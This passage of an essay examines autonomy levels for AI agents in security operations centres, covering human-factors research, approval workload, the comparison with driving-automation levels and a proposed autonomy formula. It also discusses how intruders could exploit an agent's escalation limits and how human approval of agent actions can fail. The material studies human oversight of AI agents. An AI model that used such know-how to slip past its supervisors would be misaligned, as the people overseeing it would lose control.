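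Response actions are different because a command, such as one to isolate a laptop, runs at a particular moment, and a level can accurately record whether a person had to consent. Bradshaw and colleagues support their case with examples and earlier research, but do not compare teams that designed their work around levels with teams that did not.

### Levels that change during the work

The level of autonomy usually changes during an incident. An agent may isolate the first few laptops by itself. If it then finds the intruder on the server that controls everyone's passwords, the SOC may want a person to approve every step, because a mistake there could lock out the whole company. Once the intruder is gone, the SOC may let the agent act alone again.

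Supporters of levels accept this. Mica Endsley, who studies how operators keep track of automated systems, uses a scale from fully manual work to full autonomy. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she lets the level for a given task shift over time as needs change. Researchers call systems that make these shifts during operation adaptive automation. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reviewed research on what appears to be this approach and visited a plant designer that was developing it. It found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also found some support, from a limited number of studies, for the idea that such systems help people notice a failure and recover from it.

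*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) recounts what a US Federal Aviation Administration working group learned from airlines that had tried fixed levels in daily operations. Several airlines began with policies that ranked cockpit automation in a strict order. But pilots choose the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately and in many combinations, so no such order existed. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

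Separate levels for each function, with rules for changing them, would fit the cockpit better. But Jamieson and Skraaning warn that this leads toward a separate description of each situation, which defeats the purpose of a general scale. Zeltser's matrix carries the same risk. If a SOC has 60 levels and sets them separately for day and night, it has 120 to maintain. A third setting for major incidents brings the total to 180, and an analyst has to know which applies during an attack. A SOC that changes levels during an incident therefore needs to show the current level wherever analysts approve actions and record who changed it.

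### The 2018 dispute among human-factors researchers

In 2018 the engineering researcher David Kaber wrote the lead article for a special issue of a human-factors journal, and other specialists replied. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists criticisms he collected, including that some levels should never be used, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they may not address the right design question.

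Kaber nevertheless wanted to improve levels, and proposed more detailed descriptions that would include each level's likely effects on an operator's performance, workload and grasp of the situation, in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. For a SOC, the description of "acts after approval" would include an estimate of how many requests an analyst can handle and how often the analyst will approve a bad one.

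Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, later summarized the replies. Endsley still found levels useful, but only as one factor among several, including interface design. Cummings saw no use for them in design beyond classifying systems. Neelam Naikar objected that a level describes who does what, but a designer also needs to know who can do what. The difference matters for SOCs. Two may both let an agent isolate laptops on its own overnight, but only one may have an analyst on duty who could do it by hand if the agent stopped.

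Sheridan, who helped create the original ten levels, doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science. According to EE World, he expected it to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms, wrote the harshest reply. Researchers had been calling for data on how people perform alongside machines since Fitts published his list in 1951. In 1985 another researcher predicted that there would probably never be enough data of the necessary precision, and Jamieson and Skraaning agree. They reject Kaber's argument that researchers should keep levels until something better is available, because a model that predicts badly can mislead a designer even when there is no replacement.

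They also report that at an oil-drilling industry workshop in 2014, a software architect said his technical group had spent several meetings reviewing the best-known scales. He asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes. This was only one workshop, and its participants designed drilling equipment rather than writing policy for its use.

The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Kaber places the original levels in the concept phase of a project and recommends other methods for testing and operation. Jamieson and Skraaning say that levels may not last beyond the conceptual phase. This supports using levels to discuss what a SOC wants to delegate, but not to replace observing how analysts work once the software is running.

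### What happens when the automation fails

Endsley and Kiris ran an influential experiment on this problem in 1995. People made decisions in a car-navigation task with varying help from an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying stored rules. The experiment compared five arrangements: the person decided alone, the program offered advice, the program acted with the person's consent, the program acted unless the person vetoed it, or the program decided everything. Then the program failed, and people had to decide unaided.

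People took longer to decide after full automation than after working by hand. They had noticed the basic facts about as well but understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the likely cause was the change from actively working on a problem to passively watching a solution, and that keeping some control reduced the loss. *Automation in Aviation*, from the US nonprofit research organization MITRE, reproduces a graph from the experiment and says that a whole generation of such research has been forgotten.

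In a SOC, an analyst who has watched an agent close alerts all night might remember which laptops were involved but be unable to explain why their activity was harmless. If the agent then stops working, the analyst has to work out the reasons from the beginning.

Endsley later described a wider problem, the automation conundrum, in *From Here to Autonomy*. The more reliable and autonomous a system becomes, the less its operators know about what is happening and the less likely they are to be able to take over. She counts cybersecurity among the fields where overseeing such systems is a significant challenge. Improving an agent can therefore make its operators less able to catch the errors it still makes.

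Kaber adds that people lose practice when early automation takes over the simple, frequent cases. This becomes dangerous when their ability to handle moderately difficult cases fades faster than engineers can automate those cases. A SOC that hands all its phishing reports to an agent has this problem if its analysts get worse at investigating stolen passwords before the agent gets good at it.

#### The meta-analysis

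In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes how they chose the experiments (DOA stands for degree of automation). Each had to vary how much a machine did and measure performance on the automated task, as well as either performance after an unexpected failure or the operator's situation awareness before one. They found 18 suitable studies.

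With more automation, people performed better and had less work while it functioned. When it failed, they performed worse and had a weaker grasp of the situation. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens and colleagues illustrate it with software that helps surgeons find their way inside a patient's body. More automated software should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but should also make its errors more damaging.

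The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analyzing information to selecting an action. By that measure, an agent that only shows an analyst the evidence about a laptop is safer than one that proposes isolating it, even if the second agent waits for approval. A SOC therefore can't assume that analysts will keep understanding what is happening just because they make the final decision.

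The main weakness of the meta-analysis is that only four of its 18 studies used participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at these four separately and added early results from their own experiment. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether results consistently rise or fall as automation increases. The results hardly resemble the meta-analysis's overall pattern. For routine performance, tau was 1 among airline pilots, who did better with more automation. It was −0.816 among military personnel who directed drones in a simulator but were not experts at that task, which means they did worse with more automation. In the other three studies it was 0, and for a group of air traffic controllers it was 0 on all six measures, from workload to recovery after a failure.

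Five studies cannot establish that the effect is absent among professionals. Tau also doesn't measure the size of a difference, and Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking method behind these figures. But the figures show that confident claims about trained operators went beyond the evidence. Johnson (2025), writing about human-centered industry, still describes the trade-offs as clear and cites the meta-analysis.

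#### The power-plant experiment

For *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning studied expert operators in a simulator of an entire nuclear power plant control room. The operators ran test procedures on the pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three increasing degrees of help from software. At one point a valve failed to close.

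The operators handled the faulty valve about equally well at every degree of automation. Their measured situation awareness improved with more automation, which Jamieson and Skraaning had described in their earlier paper as a large effect (partial eta-squared of 0.30). The degree of automation accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in scores that other measured factors did not explain. The researchers concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

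Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the model. The valve failed, but the software that guided the operators kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, and it is not surprising that working software helped operators deal with broken equipment. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so nobody could compare normal work with work after a failure.

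They also criticized the measure of situation awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current readings. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing that the valve is open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a real difference. The operators' own ratings showed more trouble staying involved as automation increased, as the model predicts.

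The first objection matters most for a SOC. The failed valve corresponds to an attack that takes an unexpected turn while the agent is working properly. The experiment gives some reason to think that a well-designed agent would help in that case, or at least do no harm. It provides little evidence about an agent that blames a harmless program and proposes isolating the wrong server, which is the mistake a human approver is supposed to catch.

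Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked professionals in realistic settings, and they consider it an open question whether the model applies to such work. None of the participants in the 18 studies were SOC analysts. A SOC that applies either result to its own staff is therefore extrapolating, and it has more reason to measure how often its analysts catch the agent's errors than to trust a prediction based on the agent's level.

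### The cost of approving every action

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without enough checking, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. An analyst might approve the isolation of a healthy server because the agent labeled it infected, or ignore a strange login because the agent rated it harmless. Requiring approval guards only against the first error, because an agent that misses an attack doesn't propose an action for the analyst to review.

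Approval also takes time. Suppose an agent proposes 200 response actions a day, and an analyst needs three minutes for each one to read the evidence, consider the effect and decide. Reviewing them all takes ten hours, which is more than one person's full shift.

The delay matters as much as the total. If all 200 proposals arrive evenly during an eight-hour shift, there is a new one every 2.4 minutes, and one analyst who takes three minutes on each falls steadily behind. A proposal that arrives two hours into the shift waits half an hour for a decision, and by then the average intruder in CrowdStrike's data has moved to another machine. By the end of the shift, the analyst has decided 160 cases and 40 are still waiting.

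Adding a second analyst would clear the queue, and so would spending 30 seconds on each case, which cuts the daily total to one hour and 40 minutes. At that speed an analyst can do little more than check that the proposal looks normal, and automation bias can have its greatest effect. The approval log would not necessarily show which option was used, because it lists a person's name beside every action either way.

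As an agent becomes more accurate, each hour an analyst spends approving its proposals prevents fewer mistakes. Suppose 2% of the proposals are wrong, or four a day, and the analyst catches half of them. Ten hours of work then prevent two mistakes, at five hours each. If the agent improves until only one proposal a day is wrong, and the analyst still catches half, each prevented mistake takes 20 hours. It would take much less time to let the agent wrongly isolate one employee's laptop and then reconnect it, but 20 hours may be well worth spending to prevent the deletion of a customer database.

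These sums are a problem for every level that relies on a person approving each action, such as Zeltser's L2, Gartner's Level 3 and SRA's Level 4. These levels don't distinguish a SOC with five proposals a day from one with 200, although careful checks are realistic only in the first. Mellen's rule that an analyst must validate everything the AI does has the same limit. Approving every action is a sensible way to start with a new agent, while volumes are low and the SOC is still learning what the agent gets wrong, but an organization should not assume it is safe regardless of volume.

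A SOC could require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. If 30 of the 200 are hard to undo, an analyst could spend six minutes on each, twice as long as before, and finish in three hours. The agent would carry out the other 170 alone, and analysts could review a tenth of them afterwards. At three minutes each, the reviews would take another 51 minutes, bringing the total to just under four hours. But some isolations will be wrong, and employees will notice them before the SOC does.

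The SOC can also test whether its approvals work by adding deliberately wrong proposals to the queue, blocked from running, and counting how many the analysts reject. If a team approves eight of ten planted mistakes, its approval step provides little oversight.

### Control as a separate axis

Most scales assume that more automation means less human control, and one method of calculating SOC autonomy treats it as the inverse of human involvement. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects that assumption and puts automation and human control on separate axes. An airbag has high automation and low human control, because it has to inflate before anyone could decide. Playing a piano involves high human control and low automation. A digital camera can be high in both, since it sets the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the picture and can override the settings.

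Shneiderman wants designers to aim for systems that are high on both axes wherever possible. He also warns against excess, and his examples of disasters caused by excessive autonomy include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Patriot missile system's destruction of two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war.

On these axes, a SOC could have strong control over an agent that isolates laptops immediately if analysts set its limits in advance, see the reason for each isolation, can reverse any isolation with one command, and can stop the agent. An agent that sends 200 approval requests to one tired analyst is less automated, but probably gives the SOC less control too. The number of approvals is therefore a poor measure of control.

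But the axes are not fully independent. Control after the fact works only if somebody can undo the action, so people can control a permanent deletion only beforehand. Shneiderman's diagram also includes no test for when control is high, so a vendor could present a stop button as control on its own diagram even if nobody is awake to press it.

### Levels that name the person's role

In their 2025 paper on AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang kept a single scale but defined each of its five levels by what the user does. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from how capable the agent is, so a developer could offer the same agent at any level.

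| Level | User's role | What it could mean for a suspicious laptop |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The analyst directs the work and asks the agent for particular searches |
| L2 | Collaborator | The analyst and the agent plan and investigate together, and either can take over a step |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the analyst for advice, such as whether the employee is traveling |
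| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone but needs consent for specified actions, or help when it gets stuck |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the analyst can watch and stop it |

These levels meet some of the objections. The Defense Science Board complained that levels direct attention to the computer, but each level here describes a person's job. L2 and L3 also describe shared work, which Bradshaw and colleagues thought levels ignored. The login from Lisbon is an L2 or L3 investigation, depending on whether the analyst or the agent took the lead. The scale also separates an approver, who decides particular cases, from an observer, who has to notice a problem before intervening. If an isolation takes seconds, an observer will usually be too late to prevent it.

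The word "user" describes someone who asks an agent to book a flight better than it describes the people involved in a SOC. The analyst on shift may be an approver, while the manager who wrote the agent's limits only observes, and the employee whose laptop goes offline has no role. Jamieson and Skraaning met a similar difficulty in planning highly automated nuclear plants. They had to decide whether the crew should deal with many software agents or with one that represents the others, and whether a single crew member should talk to it or everyone should hear the exchange. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels. A SOC faces the same decisions when several analysts share an agent, because two of them may give it conflicting answers about the same laptop.

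Naming the role also doesn't show whether a person can perform it. An analyst who gets five requests in a shift and one who gets 200 are both called approvers. A SOC that adopts these levels would need to add a limit to the role, such as 30 requests per analyst per shift, and decide what the agent should do with requests beyond it.

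## Whether the comparison with self-driving cars holds

Feng, McDonald and Zhang define each level by the person's role, much as J3016, the standard behind the driving levels, does. Companies that borrow J3016's numbers for SOCs often leave out the levels' definitions. Those definitions depend on five terms, and the comparison holds only as far as each term has a counterpart in a SOC.

| J3016 term | What it settles for a car | Nearest SOC counterpart | Where SOC frameworks cover it |
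|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic driving task | What somebody must do throughout a trip | Handling one type of alert from arrival to closure | SentinelOne, as the "dynamic security task" |
| Operational design domain | Where and when a feature may drive | The machines, accounts and actions open to an agent, and the hours it works | SentinelOne by name; Zeltser's L3 limits and AiSOC's approved targets do a similar job |
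| Request to intervene | When a person must take over | Passing a case to an analyst | SentinelOne by name; Shuja and Zeltser as exceptions for a person to handle |
| Fallback | Who responds to a failure | An on-call analyst, or the agent's own shutdown procedure | Partly, in Gartner's circuit breakers and rollback |
| Minimal risk condition | The stable stop that ends a trip | None that suits every machine | Missing from SentinelOne's definitions |

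SentinelOne, whose scale borrows the most from driving, does not define fallback either. Its software can ask an analyst for help, but the definitions don't cover what should happen if nobody answers.

### A task with no fixed limits

The driving task consists of the same six activities for every car, so two driving features at the same level do comparable work. SentinelOne's dynamic security task, however, can be almost any security job, so vendors could claim Level 3 both for a product that sorts phishing reports and for one that stops ransomware from spreading.

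J3016 also requires a Level 3 system to detect and respond to everything that matters on the road. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explains this requirement in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). General Motors' Super Cruise steers and controls speed without the driver's hands on the wheel, but it is Level 2 because the driver still has to watch for hazards such as something falling off the truck ahead. Wendling rejects any level between Levels 2 and 3, arguing that a company cannot claim its system does the whole task and then ask the driver to keep watching in case it makes a mistake.

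The SOC equivalent of the fallen cargo is an attack that raises no alert. An AI SOC agent that investigates only the alerts other tools raise will miss it, so people still have to hunt for such attacks. If the task is defending the organization, this agent is at Level 2, however independently it handles those alerts. A vendor can legitimately reach Level 3 by narrowing the task to one type of alert, but buyers then need to know the task as well as the level.

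A playbook that isolates one laptop and then stops resembles automatic emergency braking. J3016 excludes emergency braking from driving automation because it intervenes only momentarily, yet SentinelOne, Darktrace and SRA all put playbooks like this one at Level 1. J3016 would exclude the driving equivalent of much of what SOC scales grade.

### Conditions that an attacker can change

A self-driving car's operating conditions, such as fog, don't change in response to what the car can handle, but an intruder can study a SOC's defenses and adapt to them. For example, if an agent asks for help whenever an administrator's account is involved, the intruder can stay on ordinary accounts for as long as possible.

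SentinelOne would start Level 4 systems where the threats are well defined, but the attacker chooses the threats. A SOC can set firm limits only on things it controls, such as which machines an agent may isolate and how many. An intruder can exploit even these limits. If the agent must stop and ask after ten isolations in an hour, an intruder could trigger ten false alarms on unimportant laptops before attacking the machine they want.

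An agent's past record also predicts its future performance less reliably than a car's does. Next month's roads will mostly resemble this month's, so a long record without crashes is evidence that a car will stay safe. A SOC agent may have a clean record because it is good, or because no capable attacker has tried to fool it yet. Planted test attacks help distinguish the two, but testers would have to keep changing their methods as real intruders do.

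### Requests that go to a team

A car's request to intervene goes to the one person in the driver's seat. SentinelOne compares this to one analyst working on one investigation, but it expects that each analyst will soon handle many investigations at once, just as one person can monitor several highly automated vehicles. The remote operations center of a driverless taxi fleet is therefore a better comparison for a SOC than the driver's seat.

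The 2021 edition of J3016 distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. In Wendling's example, a driverless car is stuck behind a double-parked vehicle and can pass it only by crossing into the opposing lane. If a person in the operations center steers the car around the vehicle with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the car is at Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the car carries out the maneuver itself, that is remote assistance, and the car is at Level 4.

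The same distinction works well in a SOC. If an agent cannot tell whether a login from abroad is genuine, an analyst might reply that the employee is traveling and let the agent finish the case. That analyst has assisted the agent, whereas one who takes over the investigation has done the agent's job. A SOC that counts both as "escalations" cannot tell how much of the work its agent does.

Companies that run driverless fleets have also had to consider the people who answer the vehicles' requests for help. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium affiliated with SAE International, published guidance in August 2026 on training and testing remote assistants. It covers initial qualification, recurrent and remedial training, performance measurement, interface design and the assistants' well-being. SOCs could borrow this kind of guidance as easily as the autonomy levels.

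An attack can produce far more requests for help at once than ordinary traffic. Suppose an agent is working on 40 unrelated cases and needs help with one in 20, so the analyst gets two requests. If an intruder then uses one stolen administrator password on 40 machines, the agent may ask for help with all of them at once. At three minutes each, one analyst would need two hours. Requests on a shared screen may also go unanswered because each analyst assumes a colleague has taken them. A SOC therefore needs a rule for who owns each request, which a car doesn't need.

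### A person who may be asleep

A Level 3 car relies on a person who may have stopped watching the road. Wendling points out that a car can't realistically hand over control in the middle of an emergency, and that German law already reflects this. The car has to manage the urgent part itself before handing over.

Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, discusses slow responses in Safe Autonomy's *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024). The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping assumes the driver will take over within ten seconds, but it also requires the car to do something reasonable if the driver does not. Koopman thinks a single threshold is too simple, because a driver may be asleep or absorbed in a film. He wants the car to slow down and then stop in the safest place it can reach. In arguing that the car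 is safe, a manufacturer could count on many drivers responding quickly, provided the worst cases are rare enough.

In a SOC, the ten seconds might become ten minutes, but the reasoning still applies. The fastest intruder CrowdStrike has recorded reached a second machine in less time than an on-call analyst would need to get out of bed. An agent that finds an intruder on an employee's laptop at three in the morning should therefore isolate the laptop before calling the analyst. If the analyst hasn't answered after ten minutes, the agent could call a second person and suspend the employee's account.

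Suppose each analyst sleeps through one call in ten. With 150 night calls a year, a SOC with one person on call would miss about 15. A second person would cut this to one or two if the two miss calls independently, but a phone network outage could make both miss the same call. The SOC still needs to plan what the agent does when neither person answers.

Koopman observes that a Level 3 car that can cope with a driver who is slow to respond is arguably already a very limited Level 4 car. Likewise, a SOC agent with a good plan for unanswered calls is arguably already a very limited Level 4 agent. Without such a plan, a SOC needs someone awake, whatever level the vendor assigns to the agent.

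### The missing safe state

A driverless car in trouble can usually pull over and stop, which ends most of the danger it poses, but if a SOC agent stops, the intruder carries on. The agent can isolate a machine instead, but isolating a payment server stops sales. Leaving it connected might let an intruder copy customers' card numbers. The better choice depends on how strong the evidence is, what the server holds and how long help will take to arrive.

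Even in driving, the safe state is hard to define. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) identifies a circular definition in J3016. If the minimal risk condition is the best state a system can reach given its faults, then a car that can only stop in its traffic lane always reaches it. Such a car would qualify for Level 4, and Level 3 would disappear as a category.

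The commentary proposes the term *attainable* for the condition the system can reach with whatever faults it has, and *expected* for the condition it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, assuming the system itself has no faults. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may only be able to stop in its lane, although a working system would have reached the shoulder. The car then reaches the attainable condition but not the expected one.

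The distinction between attainable and expected states is useful in a SOC. Suppose an agent loses its connection to the product that isolates laptops and can only open a ticket. The ticket is the attainable state, and an isolated laptop is the expected one. A vendor should count this case as a failure rather than a successful handover. If the laptop never had the security product installed, no agent could have isolated it that way, and the ticket may also be the expected state.

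But somebody has to decide what the expected state is, and it varies from machine to machine. A SOC might choose something like this:

| Machine | Expected state if the agent cannot finish the case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's laptop | Isolated, with the on-call analyst notified | One person loses some working time |
| Payment server | Running, but connected only to the bank, with the service's owner called | Sales continue while most of the intruder's routes close |
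| Server that controls passwords | Unchanged, with the head of incident response called | A mistaken isolation could lock out the whole company |

In the last row, an intruder stays on the company's most sensitive server, which is defensible only if somebody will answer the call quickly. A company that can't guarantee a quick answer might reasonably choose isolation.

A carmaker assigns a level because it designs the fallback and knows what a safe stop looks like. A security vendor can supply software that reliably reaches a given fallback state, but it doesn't know which of its customers' servers process payments, so the customer has to choose the state. A Level 4 claim for response actions therefore requires the customer's decisions as well as the vendor's design.

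### Criticism of the levels within driving

Some specialists think the levels have been bad for driving. Brad Templeton, a consultant who worked on Google's early self-driving cars, wrote Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018) after fatal crashes involving Tesla and Uber vehicles. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had published its own levels. Templeton complains that the numbers imply an order of development that never existed. The first vehicle on sale was a slow shuttle with no passenger controls, which would be Level 4. Tesla's Level 2 Autopilot came later and used entirely different technology, and Audi's Level 3 traffic-jam feature came after that.

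Templeton believes that drivers who think of Autopilot as almost a self-driving car pay less attention to the road, and that this attitude played a small but real role in the Tesla deaths. He argues this without crash data. He also blames carmakers for wanting to look more advanced than they were. He would separate driver assistance from self-driving cars, and sort self-driving cars by where they can drive, such as highways, fast city streets and slow ones.

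The EE Times Europe column *Is the Spec for Vehicle Automation Levels a Dead End?* (2021) similarly argues that technology that makes people safer drivers and technology that replaces them are "parallel, not convergent", and that Level 3 creates the illusion that one leads to the other. On this view, a company could keep improving its driver assistance for years without getting closer to a driverless car.

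This objection applies only partly to SOCs. An agent that closes alerts overnight has to be right when nobody is watching, so an assistant's success at answering an attentive analyst's questions is weak evidence that it could do that job. But a SOC can switch one agent from proposing isolations to carrying them out, and the log of earlier proposals shows what it would have done alone. Moving from assistance to autonomy is therefore a smaller step than in driving, at least for agents that already propose specific actions.

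Koopman argues that even experts misread the levels. In Streetsblog's *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), he criticizes a survey by the research firm J.D. Power, an MIT consortium and a group that educates the public about automated vehicles. The researchers asked drivers to define a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle" and marked their answers against J3016. But J3016 rejects the term "self-driving" and reserves "full" automation for Level 5, so one answer they marked correct was wrong. Koopman concludes that educators should stop using the levels to teach the public.

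While the system in a Level 3 car is working properly, noticing objects is the system's job. In Safe Autonomy (2021), he describes another common mistake, which is expecting the person in the car to notice objects the system misses. SOCs can easily make the same mistake. If a manager expects analysts to catch a "Level 3" agent's errors as it works, the analysts are doing the continuous supervision that J3016 associates with Level 2, and the manager should staff the shift accordingly.

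Companies can also exploit the levels to avoid regulation. Koopman explains in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that many US state laws on autonomous vehicles apply only from Level 3 upward. A company testing a prototype driverless taxi can call it Level 2 because somebody is supervising it, even if that person is in a remote office watching ten vehicles. Koopman calls this the Level 2 loophole and wants regulators to treat cars that make turns at intersections under a driver's supervision the same way as Level 3 cars. A security vendor could do something similar by keeping an approval button in a product that generates more requests than anyone can read.

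One level can also cover very different systems. Companies described both Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and slow shuttles on their own track at Heathrow Airport as Level 4. Where each vehicle could go and what surroundings it needed mattered to passengers and cities, but the level specified neither.

### The reply from the standard's committee

Wendling accepts that the levels could have been different. "J3016 is a convention," she told SAE International, and its merit is being comprehensive and coherent. She tells critics that they could not have the argument without the language the standard gave them. She regards J3016 as an engineering document for people who will take the time to read it, and SAE publishes a simpler chart for everyone else.

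*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024), a research report published by SAE International, offers a related defense by tracing how the standard changed as the field learned more. This history suggests that a classification can be useful without being right the first time. The appeal to expert readers has a weak point, Kim (2026) notes, because the media and the public also discuss the levels, and the standard's language makes no allowance for them.

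The reply is convincing for engineers, but it doesn't yet help SOC scales. A convention works because people share it, and SOC scales use the format of J3016 without the agreement behind it. Wendling says a carmaker that sold a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would risk serious liability, and that its competitors would probably expose it. Competitors cannot easily do that to a security vendor that writes its own scale, since the product meets the vendor's own definition.

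SAE International and ISO began a joint project to revise J3016 in August 2023. In October 2025 a standards catalogue listed the 2021 edition, which is still the published one, as an ["International Standard to be revised"]. The UN lane-keeping regulation does not use J3016's levels, while the state laws that Koopman criticizes depend on them.

### Bounded operating conditions

The best defense of the driving comparison is that it makes people state the conditions in which a system works. No car drives itself everywhere, and John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, said in 2018 that autonomy would always have some constraint on it. Templeton called Level 5 science fiction and Level 4 the only meaningful level. For a SOC, the comparison leads people to ask which machines and actions software can handle, and during which hours, rather than whether it can run the whole center.

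A domain can even be easier to enforce in a SOC than on a road. Koopman argues that a car should refuse to operate outside its domain, because drivers can't judge when haze has become fog or when lane markings are too faded for the camera. J3016 doesn't require this. Many SOC conditions have no such gray area. A laptop is either on the approved list or not, and software can check the list before every action. For an agent that isolates laptops, the domain might be:

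- laptops the company manages, except those of the on-call staff;
- laptops whose logs have arrived within the last five minutes;
- no more than ten isolations an hour.

If any condition fails, the agent stops isolating machines, leaves the existing isolations in place and calls an analyst. A clear limit also helps the people who supervise the agent. Koopman suggests that a car that stops at most traffic lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none, because the driver of the second car knows to watch for the lights. Similarly, analysts will find an agent that never touches servers easier to work with than one that handles most of them.

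AVSC has published a list of variables that makers can use to describe a driving system's domain in consistent terms. A similar list for SOCs, covering types of machine, permitted actions, data sources and hours, would probably help buyers more than another set of levels. A vendor could then say that its agent isolates up to ten managed laptops an hour, day or night, and needs nobody on duty because each laptop stays isolated until an analyst reviews it. A buyer can test all of that in a pilot, but not whether the agent will recognize an intruder who has learned to look like an ordinary employee on an approved laptop.

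## Whether a SOC's level can be calculated or measured

SAE International leaves carmakers to assign a feature's level based on what they designed it to do. Some proposals for SOCs derive the level from numbers instead. Mohsin and colleagues calculate how much autonomy software should have for a task from the task's complexity, its risk and the analysts' trust in the software. Shuja counts how many incidents the software has already resolved without a person. Both use a table of ranges to convert the number into a level. The quality of the result depends on the inputs and the ranges, even though a number looks more objective than a vendor's description.

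### A formula for autonomy

Mohsin and colleagues adapted J3016 into five levels and gave each a range of values for A, the degree of autonomy, which is meant to run from 0 to 1. They also label the levels as human in, on or out of the loop, though the labels don't always match the levels' descriptions.

| Level | A | What the software does | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | About 0 | Nothing | Reads logs, connects events and responds by hand |
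| 1, AI-assisted | 0.2–0.4 | Scores alerts and recommends actions | Makes the decisions |
| 2, semi-autonomous | 0.4–0.6 | Prepares responses and waits for approval of critical actions | Approves or rejects them |
| 3, conditionally autonomous | 0.7–0.8 | Removes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates machines | Reviews the work and handles uncertain or new cases |
| 4, fully autonomous | 0.9–1.0 | Handles incidents from detection to recovery | Audits decisions and sets policy |

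The formula is:

A = 1 − (λ1·C + λ2·R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the software, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights λ1 and λ2, also between 0 and 1, set how much complexity and risk count. The first bracket measures how demanding the task is, the second measures how far trust falls short of 1, and their product is the amount of autonomy the software loses.

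Suppose a SOC sets both weights to 0.5 and considers letting an agent remove phishing emails. It scores the task's complexity at 0.4, its risk at 0.6 and its trust in the agent at 0.5. Both brackets come to 0.5. Their product is 0.25, and subtracting it from 1 gives an A of 0.75. That is Level 3, so the agent may remove the emails by itself.

A second formula, H = 1 − A, gives the degree of human involvement, which is 0.25 for the phishing task. This calculation doesn't require observing analysts, and the result can't show whether they spend a quarter as much time on the task as before, approve a quarter of the removals or do something else.

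Trust has its own formula:

T = α1·E + α2·P + α3·(1 − U)

E stands for how well the software explains itself, P for its past performance and U for its uncertainty. The three weights have to add up to 1, which keeps T between 0 and 1. Mohsin and colleagues don't require the weights on complexity and risk to add up to 1.

### What the port exercises measured

In the framework's case study, Mohsin and colleagues placed CyberAlly, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models, in a simulated SOC that defended a port. They ran a series of exercises with four attackers and ten defenders. The attackers tried to falsify the depth readings that ships rely on, tamper with a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and disrupt a driverless train that supplies the port. CyberAlly sorted alerts, gathered evidence, opened tickets and talked to the defenders in a chat channel.

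Mohsin and colleagues report that the share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, the time for an investigation from three hours to one, and the average time to respond from eight hours to 90 minutes. The share of tickets opened automatically rose from 10% to 75%. But they do not describe a comparable team that worked without CyberAlly, so some of the gain may have come from what defenders learned in earlier exercises.

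Mohsin and colleagues also don't report how many attacks CyberAlly missed. An assistant can cut false positives by closing more alerts, including some that may be real. An exercise is an unusually good place to count such mistakes because the attackers know everything they did. Mohsin and colleagues describe wrong classifications as rare and mention that analysts reversed some unintended blocks, but give no figure for either. They credit another framework, A²C, with fewer missed incidents in a prototype. A²C switches between automating a task, advising the analyst and working through the case together.

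The larger gap for the formula is that the case study gives no values for A, C, R or T. CyberAlly started at Level 1, where analysts checked everything. As they came to trust it, it moved to Level 2 for phishing and alerts, and eventually to Level 3 for low-risk tasks. This is a sensible way to introduce an agent, but it doesn't require the formula. The exercises suggest that an assistant can help a SOC and that the assistant's autonomy can grow in stages, but they don't test whether the formula picks the right level.

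Researchers could test the formula by scoring each task before an exercise, calculating its level, and having some teams work at that level and others one level higher or lower. If the formula is useful, the teams at the calculated level should do better on a measure chosen in advance, such as the number of machines lost to the attacker plus the number isolated by mistake.

### Some awkward results

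Even without an exercise, a few calculations show that the formula can produce bad results. Suppose both weights stay at 0.5, the task is easy and fairly safe, with complexity and risk both at 0.2, and nobody trusts the software at all. The first bracket is 0.2 and the second is 1, so A is 0.8. That puts the software at Level 3, where it may act by itself, even if the SOC installed it that morning.

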